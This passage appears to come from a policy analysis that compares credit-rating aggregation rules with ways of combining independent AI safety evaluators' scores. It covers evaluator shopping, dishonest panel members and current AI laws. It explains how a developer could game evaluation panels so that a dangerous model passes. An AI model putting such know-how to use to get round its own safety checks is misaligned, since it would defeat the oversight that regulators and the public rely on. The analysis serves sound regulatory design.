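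| Ratings | Best rating | Basel | US insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.03 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 5 | −1.16 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The Eurosystem now accepts five agencies, and its best-rating rule becomes more lenient with each one it adds. A second-best rule is cautious with two ratings, neutral with three, and lenient with four or more. A regulator who adopts such a rule for AI evaluators should therefore fix the number of evaluators.

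### What the formula leaves out

The Basel formula needs no prior, error rates or weights for the agencies. Anyone can check the result, and a bank cannot argue for a more convenient model of how the agencies' evidence overlaps. For risk scores of 5% and 30%, the formula gives 30%, while the precision rule described earlier gives 9.6%. The formula's result is cautious here because there are only two scores.

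Like the linear pool, the formula never gives a result outside the range of the scores, so the combined score cannot exceed the highest individual score, even when several evaluators have each detected part of a danger.

The formula also counts agencies as separate when they rely on the same material from the borrower. Suppose two agencies give a company an A rating after reading the same optimistic forecast, and a third, which did its own research, gives it a BB. The formula uses the two A ratings and gives a weight of 50%. If the supervisor counted the first two agencies as one, the weight would be 100%.

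The same problem affects how often the formula fails. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a weak borrower a good rating. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If two of the agencies always make the same mistake, the figure is 10%, whether or not the third agency is right.

The formula requires that the ratings mean roughly the same thing. Under the Basel standard, supervisors match each agency's grades to risk weights, taking into account how the agency defines default. Agencies must publish the actual default rate for each grade. The Eurosystem ties its scale to default probabilities and treats a one-year probability of up to 0.40% as equivalent to the BBB range. AI evaluators have no such common scale for rating a risk as "low".

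### Choosing and paying the raters

Debt issuers usually choose the agencies that rate them and pay for the ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers who can look at several ratings and publish only the most favourable. The published ratings can then be too high even if every agency is honest and right on average. Agencies nearly agree on simple assets, so issuers gain little by choosing among ratings, but they gain more when assets are complex because the agencies disagree more. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse, because issuers have more ratings to choose from.

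The test from the first section shows how this could work for AI. It flags 90% of dangerous models and 23% of safe ones, so with a prior of 10%, a model with a clean result has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a developer commissions three separate tests of this quality and publishes one clean result if it gets any. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a single test, but a 27% chance of passing at least one of the three. A regulator who sees the published score of 1.4% should therefore read it as about 3%, even though each evaluator is calibrated, because the developer selected which result to publish.

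If all three evaluators ran the same test, the developer would gain nothing by asking the second and third. Overlap between evaluators therefore limits shopping for favorable scores, though it also makes a panel less informative. Developers gain the most from shopping when evaluators use different methods and often disagree, which seems to be the case in AI evaluation today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that a lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

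Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, asked why American companies buy a third rating for their bonds, usually from Fitch, when Moody's and S&P have already rated them. They considered three explanations: the extra rating adds information, the company is shopping for a better grade, or the rating matters because of regulation. Their evidence supported only the regulatory explanation, and the extra ratings seemed to reveal little new about credit quality. Many investors face rules that separate "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or higher, from the rest. If Moody's and S&P fall on opposite sides of that line, Fitch's rating determines the bond's status under a rule that takes the middle of three ratings.

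*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2020) later found more signs of shopping, as companies were more likely to use agencies that tended to rate them relatively favourably. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less well. This goes beyond shopping among honest opinions, because the agencies changed the ratings they gave.

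The choice of formula affects how much a developer can gain from commissioning extra tests. The table uses the same test as before, with unrelated errors, and assumes that the developer submits every result:

| Tests | One clean result is enough | Two clean results are enough (Basel) | All but one must be clean (US insurance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% of dangerous models pass; 1% of safe ones fail | 2.8%; 14% | 2.8%; 14% |
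| 5 | 41%; 0.1% | 8%; 1% | 0.05%; 33% |
| 10 | 65%; almost none | 26%; almost none | almost none; 72% |

Under the Basel rule, a developer with a dangerous model can increase its chances of passing about ninefold by commissioning ten tests instead of three. The insurance rule removes this incentive but would hold back most safe models if the panel had ten members. A fixed panel of three avoids both problems, as long as the developer cannot replace an evaluator after seeing the result.

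The Basel standard tries to limit such choices by banks. A bank must tell its supervisor which agencies it will use and then use them consistently, and it may not "cherry-pick" ratings loan by loan. Agencies must disclose whether the borrower pays them, any payments for other services, and whether one client provides 10% or more of their revenue. Borrowers can still choose their agencies, however. A borrower that expects a rating below BB− may prefer no rating, since the risk weight is 150% with such a rating and 100% without one.

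In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked at audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They warned that auditors have often been compromised when the audited party selects, pays or employs them, and argued that AI auditors need to be selected and paid independently. Every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outside auditors of AI have struggled to get.

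### Panels with dishonest members

An evaluator that depends on a developer for work might report whatever the developer wants. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) looked for the best rule for combining reports when up to k of n evaluators may be dishonest. Each evaluator either flags or clears the model. The honest ones all have the same error rates, but their errors may be related in any way. The dishonest ones know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can coordinate. A rule's regret is how much worse it does than someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related.

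The best rule depends on the measure of loss. For absolute loss (the distance between the score and the truth), the best rule is the truncated mean, which drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. Some sports combine judges' scores this way.

Suppose one of ten evaluators is dishonest and half of all models are dangerous. Each honest evaluator correctly classifies 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. If the model is dangerous, the dishonest evaluator clears it, and an average of 1.8 of the nine honest evaluators clear it by mistake. The plain average is therefore wrong by (1 + 1.8)/10 = 0.28. The truncated mean drops one clearance and one flag, so in the worst case its average error is 1.8/8 = 0.225.

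Squared loss punishes confident mistakes more heavily, and the best rule is more cautious. It also ignores differences at the two ends of the scale, but it stops well short of 0% and 100%:

| Rule | 0 or 1 flags | 5 flags | 9 or 10 flags | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0% or 10% | 50% | 90% or 100% | 0.28 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Truncated mean | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0.225 | 0.225 |
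| Best rule for squared loss | 22.5% | 50% | 77.5% | 0.35 | 0.174 |

Under squared loss, the truncated mean, which drops the extreme reports, does worse in this example than plain averaging because it gives 0% or 100% even when one of the ten evaluators disagrees. A regulator can use the truncated mean to make a decision, but should use the more cautious rule to estimate a probability. That rule requires the prior and the evaluators' error rates, while the truncated mean requires only k.

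Guo and Kong found that regret depends on the share of dishonest evaluators, not their number. Ten dishonest evaluators out of 100 do as much damage as one out of ten, so enlarging the panel helps only if the new members are more honest. There is also a limit to the share any rule can tolerate, which is 37.5% in the example. At that point the regulator might as well ignore the panel. If honest evaluators were right only 60% of the time, the limit would be about 17%.

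The regulator will rarely know k, the number of dishonest evaluators. If it drops three reports at each end when only one evaluator is dishonest, the regret for absolute loss rises from 0.225 to 0.30. If it drops one report at each end when three are dishonest, the regret rises from 0.35 to 0.425. Neither mistake is severe in this example, and Guo and Kong show that the loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in k.

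They also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on part of the same image collection, and added dishonest ones that always contradicted the honest majority. Their rule for squared loss did best, closely followed by majority vote. The plain average did well with few dishonest classifiers and badly with many. When a few dishonest classifiers answered at random instead, averaging beat their rule, which was designed for a worse attack. Majority voting probably did well because the honest classifiers were right about 85% of the time, so dishonest votes could seldom overturn a correct majority. Evaluators looking for a new kind of hazard may be much less accurate.

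With three evaluators, the Basel result is the middle score, the same one left after dropping the highest and lowest. The Basel formula therefore protects a panel of three against one dishonest member. In a panel of five, however, two evaluators can push the Basel result as low as they like. Under the insurance rule, it would take four evaluators to do this, but two who overstate the risk could push the result up.

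Rules that drop extremes can also discard a correct warning. For more than two options, Guo and Kong remove k reports from each option and follow one of the remaining reports at random. Suppose ten evaluators recommend allowing a model, five recommend restricting it, and two recommend banning it. If up to three may be dishonest, k = 3, and the regulator allows the model with probability 7/9 and restricts it with probability 2/9. The two who recommended a ban have no influence, although they may be the only ones who found the danger.

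These results apply when each evaluator reports one of a few categories. If evaluators can instead report any probability, and the regulator knows less about their evidence, a small dishonest group can do much more damage. All the rules assume that the developer does not control who is on the panel, because a developer that picks all the evaluators can exceed any limit on the dishonest share.

### What AI law asks of outside evaluators

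The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers who sign it one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test their models. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

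The developer appoints these evaluators, and the Code sets no minimum number. The developer must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from them and explain its choice of evaluators. The Act also lets the European Commission request documents, obtain access to a model and appoint its own experts to evaluate it. The Commission could get a score from someone the developer did not pick, but it has no formula for combining that score with the others.

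California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent of third-party involvement when they release a new model. It does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as possible and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

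US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to join a testing programme run by the Department of Energy before releasing a system. The department could demand code, training data and model weights. This would largely solve the problem of hidden evidence for the government, but not for the public.

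| | EU Code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators required | Yes, with exceptions; no minimum number | None | Government testing; no set number of other evaluators |
| Who chooses them | The developer; the Commission can add its own | The developer | The Department of Energy |
| Evidence that officials can obtain | Evaluators' reports, documents and access to the model | Published reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Code, data and weights |
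| Rule for conflicting findings | None | None | None |

None of these texts contains a rule for reconciling evaluators who disagree. If a developer's own team puts a risk at 5% and its outside evaluator puts it at 30%, the Code leaves the developer to weigh the two estimates and decide whether the risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. A bank with two conflicting credit ratings would have to use the worse one.

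The choice of rule can change a result considerably. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 models from 0 to 100 for safety, using test questions in several versions, such as with different wording or in a simulated workplace. When they counted only the worst answer to each question instead of the average, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points and some models changed rank. They combined a model's answers rather than evaluators' opinions, but a law that specifies neither the tests nor how to combine them leaves the same kind of choice to whoever writes the report.

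A Basel-style formula for AI would also have to specify which reports count as separate. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outside assessors who check the developer's own work, those who apply their own methods, and those who add expertise or staff. An assessor who reruns the developer's tests may catch errors in them but will miss any danger the tests cannot detect. According to the Forum, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. Under a rule that takes the second-lowest risk score, a developer could commission two reruns of its own favourable tests, and a high score from a third evaluator who found a danger using a different method would not affect the result.
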